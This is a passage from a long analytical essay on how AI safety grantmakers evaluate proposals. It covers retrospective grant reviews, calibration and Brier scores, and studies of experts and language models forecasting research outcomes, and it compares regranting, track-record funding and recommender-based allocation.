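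The bigger problem, as with Manifund's estimate for Apollo Research, is that later funding doesn't measure reduced risk. If Resolution had found a way to do the same research for $80 million, the calculated return would have halved. The return also rises with total funding for the field, which has grown. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a project that kept its share of that spending would seem to return sixfold in two years.

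The early donors can't claim credit for all of Timaeus's later funding either. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have raised the money without Manifund, and that the early support mainly let the team start several months sooner. Hoogland, Timaeus's founder, thought that the public support from Manifund's donors helped significantly to secure later grants. If so, those grants are weaker evidence that the first funders were right.

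Both the calculation and Richardson's review appeared in posts that encouraged people to donate. In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund repeats the 53-fold figure and argues that, because a few great successes can justify the cost of all the grants, looking at a few of them can prove the programme's value. This would hold if Manifund had a sound measure of what the successes were worth, but even then, as with the UK's impact case studies, they would not show whether the regrantors could tell in advance which grants would succeed. Manifund chose its highlights with hindsight, partly by asking Claude to rank past grants.

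Manifund gave Neuronpedia $2,500 in 2023, when it was still planned as a game. Neuronpedia then changed direction and built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A reviewer selecting by theory of impact could have correctly predicted that the game would not matter, and therefore missed one of Manifund's best grants.

### Projects that turned into something else

Grantees' own accounts contain more of these changes of direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten funds projects in many fields, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* presents recipients' reports with comments from the funder, Scott Alexander. One team from the 2021 round set out to build software to speed up the approval of drug trials. It made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to regulators. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety and worked on interpretability, including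 a project at Anthropic.

The original theory of impact had nothing to do with AI, so it could not have predicted this result, though a judgment about the team's mathematical ability might have. But if every such switch counted as a success, the funder's judgment could almost never be faulted, because capable people usually go on to do something worthwhile. Alexander nearly always approves of moves into AI safety, but still wondered what the original project might have achieved.

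Another grant supported a campaign for a new voting method in Seattle. The city council put a rival method on the ballot, apparently because some members hoped neither would pass, and the rival narrowly won. The campaign had caused a different reform from the one it sought, and Alexander couldn't decide whether the grant had succeeded. A study of public attitudes to deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials ended in a published paper, as planned. Alexander found this case frustrating too, because even with the finished paper he couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind.

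These accounts have gaps. Of the first 24 projects in the list, six sent no new update, and many grantees said the request had gone to spam. People whose projects failed may also be slower to reply, though one researcher reported that the work was harder than expected and had returned the money. Even an engaged funder can lose track of grants. Alexander had overlooked for years that one grantee was regularly replicating psychology studies and had finished eleven.

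### Why funders seldom look back

Sempere was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review. The fund's managers explained that, mainly, they were short of time and many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation. In 2019 Habryka planned to review past grants mainly when the same people applied again, because the review would then inform a new funding decision. This approach covers people like Turner, who applied several times, but misses those who left the field or were too embarrassed to reapply.

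Cost is a weaker excuse for never reviewing a sample of grants. One critic proposed spending 2% of the fund's total of just under $35 million on evaluation, which would have provided about $700,000. That is about $850 for each of the roughly 820 grants, enough for little more than a quick search. A review of 100 randomly chosen grants would have $7,000 for each, enough to pay for interviews and for an independent expert to read the work.

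Publishing the results is harder than paying for them. Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but kept most of this writing private. Some of the fund's managers saw the assessments, and several found them at least somewhat useful. A bad public review might make a researcher who took a sensible risk and failed feel worse, or lead other people to treat them badly. A mistaken review could do even more harm. These are good reasons to withhold names, but a funder could still publish totals and the method behind them, as Sempere did.

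In a small field, the people who know enough to judge a project often know the person who did it. Sempere excluded the five conflicted grants partly because grantees had shared information without expecting it to be used in an evaluation. A commenter on EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* wrote that many recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money were probably friends or former colleagues of the people distributing it. An outside evaluator would have fewer such ties but would find it harder to judge the quality of alignment research.

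Donors have pressed the fund on this. In 2024 a critic pointed out that the fund had given a games studio $100,000 in 2022 for a video game about a problem in AI safety, and no game had appeared. The critic asked for a thorough evaluation of all past grants. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing, and that money had been plentiful at the time but good opportunities scarce.

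A fund that expects most grants to fail can't be judged by one failure. But another critic reasonably objected that managers who expect most projects to fail will never count any single failure as a mistake, so they have little chance to learn from one. Someone else suggested that funders say in advance which grants are long shots, so that nobody can apply the label afterwards. Open Philanthropy recorded numerical forecasts about many of its grants, but the Long-Term Future Fund had no formal process for writing down what success would look like.

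The fund's managers repeatedly agreed that they should do more retrospective evaluation. In 2023 they said they were evaluating past grants, especially those that paid people to learn new skills, and hoped to involve outside groups. In 2024 a manager said the fund had commissioned some work but was unhappy with the results. The fund does not appear to have published any findings before it closed in August 2026.

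Giving What We Can, which advises donors, did evaluate how the fund worked, and recommended it in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), partly because of the quality of its applicants. Good applicants make good results more likely, but their quality doesn't show that the managers picked the best ones. When EA Funds closed the fund, it explained that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment and that a new team should not inherit the name. The managers had often applied the same standard to applicants.

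Other reviews in 2026 had made no more progress. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the organisation approached eight possible evaluators of projects that reduce catastrophic risks, and only one, which funds work on nuclear weapons, was available and ready for assessment. Giving What We Can plans to assess the Long-Term Future Fund's successor in early 2027. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The fund began work in August, so it will have few finished projects to assess by then.

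### The missing applications

No public dataset pairs alignment funders' applications, including the rejected ones, with what the applicants went on to do. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* comes closest to a full public record of one programme, listing 331 grants to 201 projects with the regrantors' reasons. It covers only grants they made, so readers can study how regrantors justify their choices but can't find out whether the projects they passed over did any worse.

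The Long-Term Future Fund should hold much of the data needed to test whether applications predict outcomes. Its managers scored written applications, and its grantees had to send progress reports every six months. Someone would still have to ask the applicants' permission and find out what the rejected ones did instead. To test theories of impact in particular, other people would have to score that part of each old application separately, without knowing the outcome.

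The fund's records would suit this test better than those of a more selective funder. The fund approved about half of the applications it considered in full, while the Alignment Project approved 7.5% of all applications, so range restriction would hide less of the managers' skill at predicting results. If the managers' scores had a 0.4 correlation with results across the applications they considered, and they chose strictly by score, the correlation among the funded half would be about 0.25. Around 120 completed projects would give an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

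An easier test would use a change in the fund's standards and need no data on rejected applications. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. An evaluator who did not know the managers' scores could compare the outcomes of those grants with those of the other 72%. If the two groups did equally well, the scores were of little use for predicting which funded projects would succeed.

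## Numerical forecasts about funded projects

A funder that writes down dated predictions with probabilities before making a grant leaves a record of what it expected. Without that record, someone has to work out the expectations afterwards, as Nuño Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. Such predictions also make a theory of impact more precise. The cautious and hopeful readers of the deception detector proposal could both call it "a plausible strategy" while giving it different chances of adoption.

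### Turning a link into a prediction

The third link in the detector's chain is that at least one leading developer uses the software. To make this a checkable prediction, the funder has to name the developers, define "use", set a deadline and decide what evidence would count. For example, it might predict that by 31 December 2029, at least one of five named companies will confirm in writing that it ran the detector on a model before releasing it.

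The central reader's 30% for this link assumes that the detector works and developers have learned of it. The chance that all three links hold is 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 8.4%. The funder could record the 30% as a conditional prediction, but it could then score the prediction only if the first two links held, which the central reader expects 28% of the time. Sixty similar grants would give it about 17 scored predictions. The funder would learn more from three separate predictions, because it could see which link failed if the project did. These would be 40% that the detector works, 28% that it works and developers learn of it, and 8.4% that one of them also uses it.

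The last two links are harder to turn into forecasts. The funder could predict how well the detector will work on models released in 2029, though these may be weaker than the models it worries about. It can't write a checkable prediction that the detector will prevent a harm that would otherwise have occurred.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Suppose two managers make predictions about the same ten grants, five of which later succeed. Ana gives every grant a 50% chance. Her calibration is perfect, because half of the grants succeeded, but her predictions don't help anyone choose between them. Ben gives five grants an 80% chance, and four of them succeed. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeds. His calibration is also perfect, and he has much better resolution, which is how well predictions separate the grants that succeed from the ones that fail.

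The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% prediction scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Ana scores 0.25 and Ben 0.16. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the events. If a share *b* of them happen, uncertainty is *b* × (1 − *b*), or 0.25 when half do. To calculate the other two parts, we sort the predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and *b*. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and its stated probability. Ben's groups had success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall rate of 0.5, so his resolution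 is 0.09. His miscalibration is 0, so his score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0, or 0.16.

Cleo sorts the grants the same way Ben does but gives probabilities of 99% and 1%. Her resolution is also 0.09, but miscalibration adds 0.036 to her score, bringing it to 0.196. A funder that could afford five grants would choose the same five on Ben's advice or Cleo's. Resolution therefore matters more than calibration for selection, since the funder could also learn to discount Cleo's confidence, but no adjustment would make Ana's predictions useful.

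### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy's staff could include predictions in the internal write-up recommending a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the predictions they had made by March 2022 across all the funder's cause areas, including farm animal welfare and global health. For example, staff gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have employees in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Of the 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 of those as true or false.

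| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Most of these probabilities were sensible, but in the last row only five of the eight events happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event really had a 95% chance, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. The forecasts in that row were therefore probably overconfident, unless several of the failures came from the same grant.

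The overall Brier score was 0.217, which breaks down as

0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217.

The staff knew roughly how often they would be right, and miscalibration added almost nothing to their forecasting error. They were much worse at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, with a resolution of only 15% of the possible 0.25. About half of their predictions fell between 40% and 70%, a range that gives a funder little guidance.

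Based on the published counts, given one event that happened and one that did not, choosing the one with the higher stated probability would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for NIH scores and citations. But the NIH figure compares grants on a single outcome, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff predicted different events for each grant, and some events are more likely than others. Anyone might guess that a new office is more likely than a trial that deliberately infects vaccine volunteers, which was another of the predicted events. Part of the 71% probably reflects this kind of general knowledge, which would not help a funder choose between two grantees.

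Staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, thought this explained the low resolution. People can become well calibrated by recognising the limits of their knowledge, but they need to gather information about the case to achieve high resolution. Staff may also have chosen to predict the things they were least sure about, which would push their probabilities towards 50%. Prieto was not sure that spending more time on each prediction would be worthwhile.

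The same staff member usually made and scored a prediction, because they were the grantee's main contact. This let staff choose easy events or interpret unclear results in their own favour, even without meaning to. Staff also had 487 overdue predictions, mainly because they waited until a grant came up for renewal to score them. They left another 115 unassessed for reasons such as vague wording, checks that would have taken too long, or conditions that were never met.

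Predictions with distant deadlines were about as accurate as the rest. This is only weakly encouraging for alignment, where results can take years, because only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict. The analysis also does not score AI grants separately. In about a quarter of the cause areas, scores were no better than 0.25, the score from always predicting 50%.

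Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but it does not appear to have published a newer analysis of their accuracy. The closest later evidence is GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health grants, could by then score 198 of the 660 predictions its researchers had made between 2021 and 2023. The researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely, which is again mild overconfidence.

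GiveWell learned more from the predictions it couldn't score than from those it could. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. It couldn't score that prediction because by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. An alignment funder that predicts the result of a future evaluation also has to make sure that someone does the evaluation on time.

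### Research ideas scored before and after the work

Most of these predictions concerned organisations and campaigns. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can judge AI research ideas in advance. Experts had already scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written some of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the others. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had produced the idea.

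This comes close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura called for in 2015. The researchers carried out ideas regardless of their scores, so range restriction can't explain a weak correlation. The table shows the average overall scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source of the idea | Ideas | Score before | Score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 19 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
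| AI | 24 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The early scores barely predicted the later ones. Among the AI's ideas, those that experts had found most exciting tended to turn out less exciting, with a correlation of −0.32. But the samples were too small to rule out a real relationship. For the human ideas, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and a correlation near 0.6 would be very useful to a funder.

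The reviewers' comments help explain the weak correlation. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but that it was entirely possible they would not. After the work was done, nearly all reviewers considered how well the method had performed. In the deception detector example, the early reviewers' approach would mean assuming that the first link holds and scoring only the rest of the chain. A funder could prevent this by asking reviewers for the probability that the method will beat a named alternative.

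The AI's ideas lost about 2.0 points and the human ideas 0.6. Part of the AI's early advantage came from promising work that was hard to deliver. Six of its ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One reviewer had thought an analysis with native speakers of several languages could be a major contribution, but it never took place. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the overall result, however. Newer models may propose better ideas, but a funder that receives AI-written applications should still expect some of the projects to turn out worse than their applications suggest.

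Only six of the 43 ideas concerned safety, and all of them could be done in three months. Larger alignment projects have more ways to fail, but their teams can also change course, which Si and colleagues did not allow.

### Language models as forecasters of research

Language models might be better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from the same published paper had performed better on a set of tests. They gave the model descriptions of the ideas without the results, and a tool for finding related papers. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, the model was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while leading models without this training did no better than chance.

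On 45 harder pairs, the trained system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for a majority vote of five experts who had each spent about nine minutes on a pair. That is 29 correct answers against 22, so luck may explain some of the difference. Greater mathematical complexity in the worse idea often misled the experts but not the system. Wen and colleagues also attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system was robust to this too. Reviewers of grant proposals can be swayed by both complexity and famous names.

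The pairs came from published papers, which leave out many failures. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried the system on 33 pairs from the unpublished projects of Si and colleagues, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. It was right on 21 (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a trained model much smaller than GPT-5 reached 77% accuracy, compared with 61% for GPT-5. However, they left out pairs of ideas with very close results, and funders often need the most help with close decisions.

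By October 2026, the leading models could make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores on eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.70 (R² = 0.49), compared with 0.36 for the weakest model. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models. But Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the programs worse. Grant applicants all propose things they hope will work, so a funder would find it harder to tell good ideas from bad ones.

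Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual improvement of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a predicted improvement of about 1.2. Any forecaster who hedges sensibly will underestimate the cases that turn out best, so this flaw is less serious than it sounds for a funder that depends on rare great successes. With an R² of 0.49, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have predicted only 0.98 for the same improvement. Actual changes were on average about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 had predicted (0.49 ÷ 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of the fitted line). Its predictions were therefore slightly too extreme, and a funder should shrink them a little further, as the optimizer's curse would suggest.

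*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in AI research. The latest models had closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which assumes that each experiment will score the same as the previous one, and the smallest error that random variation allows. But every experiment had a clear numerical score, which alignment research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that their test does not measure the ability to choose problems worth solving.

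These models could therefore help most with the first link of a theory of impact. A funder could describe the deception detector and a linear probe to a model and ask which would catch more deception on a given set of test cases. The answer would cost very little, and the team could check it within months. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict whether developers will adopt a given piece of research.

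### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch tried to predict adoption for 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donations at the end of July 2026. For each one, an AI system estimated the chance that by the end of 2028 a named outsider would "take a costly action, documented in public records" that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch used this outcome as a stand-in for impact and defined it separately for each project. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the outcome is that 250 members of parliament from certain countries appear by name on its public statements.

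The system made each forecast at three levels of funding: nothing from the donor, part of what the project still needed, and all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The table shows seven of the proposals.

| Project | Amount needed | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 | 2.7 |
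| Abram Demski | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |

A donor who looked only at the chance of success would choose Tarbell, whose journalism will probably be good enough for governments to cite even without the donation. The gain column is closer to counterfactual value, because the $0 forecast accounts for other funders stepping in. Timaeus gains little partly because it had already merged into Resolution, which has plenty of money. Projects that attract full funding are usually more promising to begin with, so comparing them with poorly funded projects would not show how much difference a donation makes.

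Dividing by cost changes the ranking again and moves AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers try out research, to the top. But the outcomes differ greatly in value. AI Safety Camp's outcome is that established safety organisations adopt two of its participants' outputs, while Transluce's is that two leading developers or government institutes document using its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch warns that its ranking does not show which projects are most worthwhile. A donor still needs a theory of impact to decide how much each outcome matters.

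Nobody can check the gain from funding a single project, because each project will receive only one amount of money, so at most one of its three forecasts can be tested. A group of donors could check the average gain by choosing at random which projects to fund. For these 18 proposals, the average forecast is 33% with no donation and 47% with the full amount. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 180 funded projects and 180 unfunded ones, which is more than the field could easily supply.

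The forecasts can't be tested until the outcomes fall due at the end of 2028, except for projects that succeed early. FutureSearch, which sells the forecasting tool, supports its claim of accuracy with results on thousands of other questions, but does not say how many of those concerned the effect of a donation. Its forecasts may also share an error. If FutureSearch underestimates how often governments and AI companies credit outside groups, many of the forecasts will be too low for the same reason, and the 18 results will provide less information than 18 independent results would.

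FutureSearch also had Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, forecast three of the proposals from the same starting information. For Transluce with no donation, Claude Code forecast 25% and FutureSearch 21%. Their forecasts were 55% and 39% for ControlAI, and 28% and 11% for GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how an AI model was trained. The gaps of 16 and 17 points for these last two projects are larger than the average gain from funding a project in full.

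Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and treated an evaluation as independent although its authors had ties to ControlAI's staff. But it found a fact that FutureSearch had missed: GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI law. This makes official use of the lab's work more likely. A donor could run several systems and investigate the proposals on which their assessments differ most.

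### What checkable outcomes leave out

FutureSearch left out proposals that did not suit its question, including Mox, a community space, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk. A funder that relied on such forecasts would tend to overlook this kind of work. Like reviewers who prefer tangible impacts, it would also tend to favour the deception detector over theoretical research. Theorists could predict that they will publish two papers by 2028, but the funder would learn almost nothing from that about whether the papers matter.

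Staff who need predictions they can check tend to predict what a funded project will do. Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) includes three sample predictions about the research institute that hosted it. The predictions were an 80% chance that the institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers, a 60% chance that it would publish at least three papers on population ethics, and a 40% chance that it would hold a workshop on forecasting existential risks. Prieto marked the last one true, with the comment "I'm here!" None of the three is about what anyone would do differently as a result of the institute's work.

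The Brier score gives these events the same weight as important ones. A manager who is right about ten hires and wrong about the one discovery that justified a grant will still have a good score. Prieto similarly says that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, and adds that some staff saw little value in predictions because the predictions had little connection to decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, goes further and argues that forecasting has not proved very useful despite substantial funding.

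If the predictions did affect decisions, people would have more reason to manipulate them. Prieto was already worried about this at Open Philanthropy, where staff chose and scored their own questions. Applicants whose funding depended on their predictions would have a much stronger incentive to choose goals they could easily meet. Someone else, such as a reviewer who doubts the proposal, could write the questions instead. Prieto thought outsiders would struggle with this because the details are often confidential and take a long time to learn. A colleague within the fund would have fewer of these problems.

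Even a reasonable proxy for a project's value can miss much of what a funder cares about. *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects* describes an experiment in which ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes 20 possible projects would receive on online forums, and the organiser then carried out some of them. The forecasters were generally too optimistic but had some success at identifying the more popular projects. The organiser separately rated 25 random forum posts for value, and the ratings correlated with upvotes at only about 0.52 (R² = 0.27), so even perfect forecasts of upvotes would have been a mediocre guide to what the organiser thought valuable.

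As a remedy, the organiser proposed having forecasters predict the marks that several judges would later give each project. Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes made similar forecasts. One of them gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A funder could ask its reviewers to predict the verdict of a panel that will examine the detector in 2029 without having read the original proposal. The forecasts could then cover theoretical work and the later links of the chain. The panel would still have to guess whether the detector will work on much stronger models, so the funder would be testing whether its reviewers can predict informed opinion in 2029, and that opinion may be wrong.

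## Choosing by people, by delegation or by lot

Forecasts of results still depend on a description of the project, but reviewers may pay less attention to that description than applicants assume. The Dutch Research Council tested this in a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. All panellists saw each applicant's CV, but a random half saw a one-paragraph summary of the research instead of the full proposal. Withholding the proposals had no detectable effect on how panellists ranked the applicants, according to the summary of a talk by the sociologist Müge Simsek in RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*.

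Either the full proposals added nothing useful to the summaries, or the panellists overlooked what they added. The experiment can't show which, because it compared the two sets of rankings with each other and not with later results. A paragraph is also long enough for a brief theory of impact, so perhaps only the extra detail made no difference. If the finding holds elsewhere, funders could save applicants a lot of work. The Dam Foundation in Norway nearly halved the total effort of writing applications when it split the process into two stages.

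### Funding people

A funder could go further and choose mainly by track record. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder that appoints biomedical scientists for several years and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually fund a specified project and come up for renewal sooner. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared how output changed over time for 73 scientists the institute had appointed and 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the institute's appointees.

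Appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The appointed scientists also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as we would expect if they were taking more risks.

This study mostly compares longer, freer and more generous funding with the ordinary kind. Committees had already picked out the scientists in both groups as exceptional. The study therefore can't show whether a funder chooses better by reading CVs than by reading proposals, though people often cite it in favour of funding people instead of projects.

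The science blog Nintil asks whether the institute helped its scientists or picked ones who were already about to do well. The best model in the study explained only 16% of the variation in whom the institute appointed. The rest was either luck or something the committee saw and the researchers could not. If it was luck, the comparison is fair, but if the committee saw promise that had not yet shown up in publications, the scientists would have produced some of the extra papers anyway.

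If the funding itself made the difference, an alignment funder has a reason to offer long grants with few conditions, but learns nothing about who should get them. If the committee was good at spotting future stars, choosing by person works, but those stars might have done nearly as well without the money.

Choosing by track record puts newcomers at a disadvantage even when their projects are just as good, because newcomers are harder to judge. Suppose half of a funder's applicants are established and half are newcomers, and the two groups' projects have the same average value and spread. If track record correlates with value at 0.5 among the established applicants but at only 0.1 among the newcomers, a sensible funder will keep its estimate for every newcomer close to the average. If it then funds the 10% of applicants with the highest estimates, it will support a fifth of the established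 applicants and practically no newcomers.

Correcting this loses little value. The projects the funder chooses are worth 0.70 standard deviations more than the average application. Reserving a tenth of the grants for newcomers lowers that to 0.68, and those newcomers will have a track record when they next apply. A funder can also hide applicants' names. The Villum Foundation in Denmark runs a scheme whose panel sees only anonymous proposals, and the Cultural Evolution Society had reviewers judge proposals first without names and then with them, as RoRI reports. In a field as small as alignment, though, reviewers could often guess who wrote a proposal.

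### Delegating to individuals

Someone who has worked with a newcomer may know things about them that no CV would show, and regranting is a way to use that knowledge. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 to spend without a committee's approval, and a grant can arrive within a week. Manifund borrows the advice "Fund people, not projects" from start-up investing, and favours making small grants to people the large funders have not noticed.

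The relationships that make regrantors well informed can also bias them. For example, Evan Hubinger made a grant to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Manifund was more excited by grants to the researchers he had mentored there, who are less visible to other funders. Hubinger would know more about those researchers' ability than almost anyone else, but he would also have more reason to want them to succeed.

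Manifund's public list of grants shows how regrantors use this freedom. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half were for $5,000 or less, which fits the plan, but the eight best-funded projects received more than half of the money. Forethought received the most, $365,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received the third most, $135,000. Both were already well known in the field. Two of the regrantors who supported Lightcone said that it struggles to get money from the usual funders, and both disclosed ties or a possible conflict of interest.

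The reasons regrantors give on Manifund still include theories of impact, but the regrantors often wrote these themselves. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply, then set out its theory of change when he explained his $200,000 grant. Ethan Perez, who gave Forethought another $100,000, wrote that its work had already opened up new areas of research for him and his collaborators. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, largely because he and his colleagues thought its founder was exceptionally capable. No other donor on the site contributed, so Becker's judgment, informed by his colleagues, decided the whole amount.

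There is some indirect evidence from the NIH that individual discretion can improve on a committee's choices. In Li and Agha's data, the few grants that staff funded despite very bad scores received more citations than the general trend would suggest. Nintil concludes that the staff had rescued promising projects. But those staff had read the panels' reviews and could negotiate changes to the projects, and a regrantor may have neither advantage.

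*How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes a lone grantmaker reading more than 100 applications for work on AI systems that accept human correction. About three quarters looked unpromising at first reading. The grantmaker wanted to spend significant time only on applications that might be either excellent or an attempt at trickery, and to turn down the merely decent ones. This is a reasonable way to look for rare great successes, but the grantmaker could reject a promising idea at first reading because it was unfamiliar and clumsily written, and nobody else would look at it again.

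Some people in the field expect delegation to grow quickly. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (November 2026) suggested that AI safety may be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave many people budgets for making grants before the exchange collapsed. Young was asking about bad grants rather than the fraud at FTX.

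### How one recommender can carry a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines delegation with discussion. Each recommender draws a curve for every organisation, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the recommenders then take turns giving a little money to whichever organisation they value most at that point. They discuss their evaluations and revise their curves before the result is final. According to SFF, funders also specify how much to defer to each recommender.

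Suppose three recommenders, Dara, Emil and Fay, each direct £600,000. The table shows how much each of them values a pound given to each of three projects, up to the amount the project can use. The last two columns compare a committee that ranks the projects by average value with the turn-taking process.

| Project and amount it can use | Dara | Emil | Fay | Average | Committee gives | Turn-taking gives |
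|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception detector, £300,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | £0 | £300,000 |
| Theory group, £900,000 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | £900,000 | £900,000 |
| Training course, £900,000 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 | £900,000 | £600,000 |

Dara spends £300,000 on the detector and the remaining £300,000 on the theory group. Emil gives everything to the theory group and Fay gives everything to the course. Emil and Fay think the detector is nearly worthless, but Dara can fund it in full without them.

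If Dara has seen something that the others missed, the process has saved a project that a committee would have rejected. This is the main attraction of the process for a funder that relies on rare great successes. But whether a project gets funded then depends on its most enthusiastic reader, who is also the one most likely to have overestimated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the main track of its 2026 round had six recommenders and $10 million to $20 million. If the recommenders' errors were independent, the highest of their six estimates would on average be too high by 1.27 standard deviations of the error. The thin evidence from Novo Nordisk also suggested that experts' objections are more reliable than their praise, but in this process one recommender's objection can't stop another's grant.

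The funders can limit the damage. If they distrusted Dara and cut Dara's share to £200,000, the detector would be £100,000 short. The 2025 round also had a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated some of the money using the average of the recommenders' views, so it behaved more like the committee in the table. An organisation's total was the sum of the amounts it was allotted under this average and three separate tracks, according to SFF (2025).

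*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's funding platform, offers a version of the same process to any large donor. When two donors both want to support a project, each would prefer the other to pay, which gives both a reason to hold back. The platform removes that reason by splitting the cost in proportion to their total giving, so a donor with $10 million in the round and one with $5 million would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 grant. A donor could still leave out a project in the hope that others will pay for it, but Zvi thinks this would be obvious to the other participants.

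Nobody on the platform can veto a donation, which matters most for projects that some people think are harmful. A reviewer who rated RLHF at −4 could argue against it but could not stop a donor who rated it at 4 from funding it. A committee may be too cautious about such projects, but when any donor can fund a project alone, the most optimistic donor decides whether it gets money.

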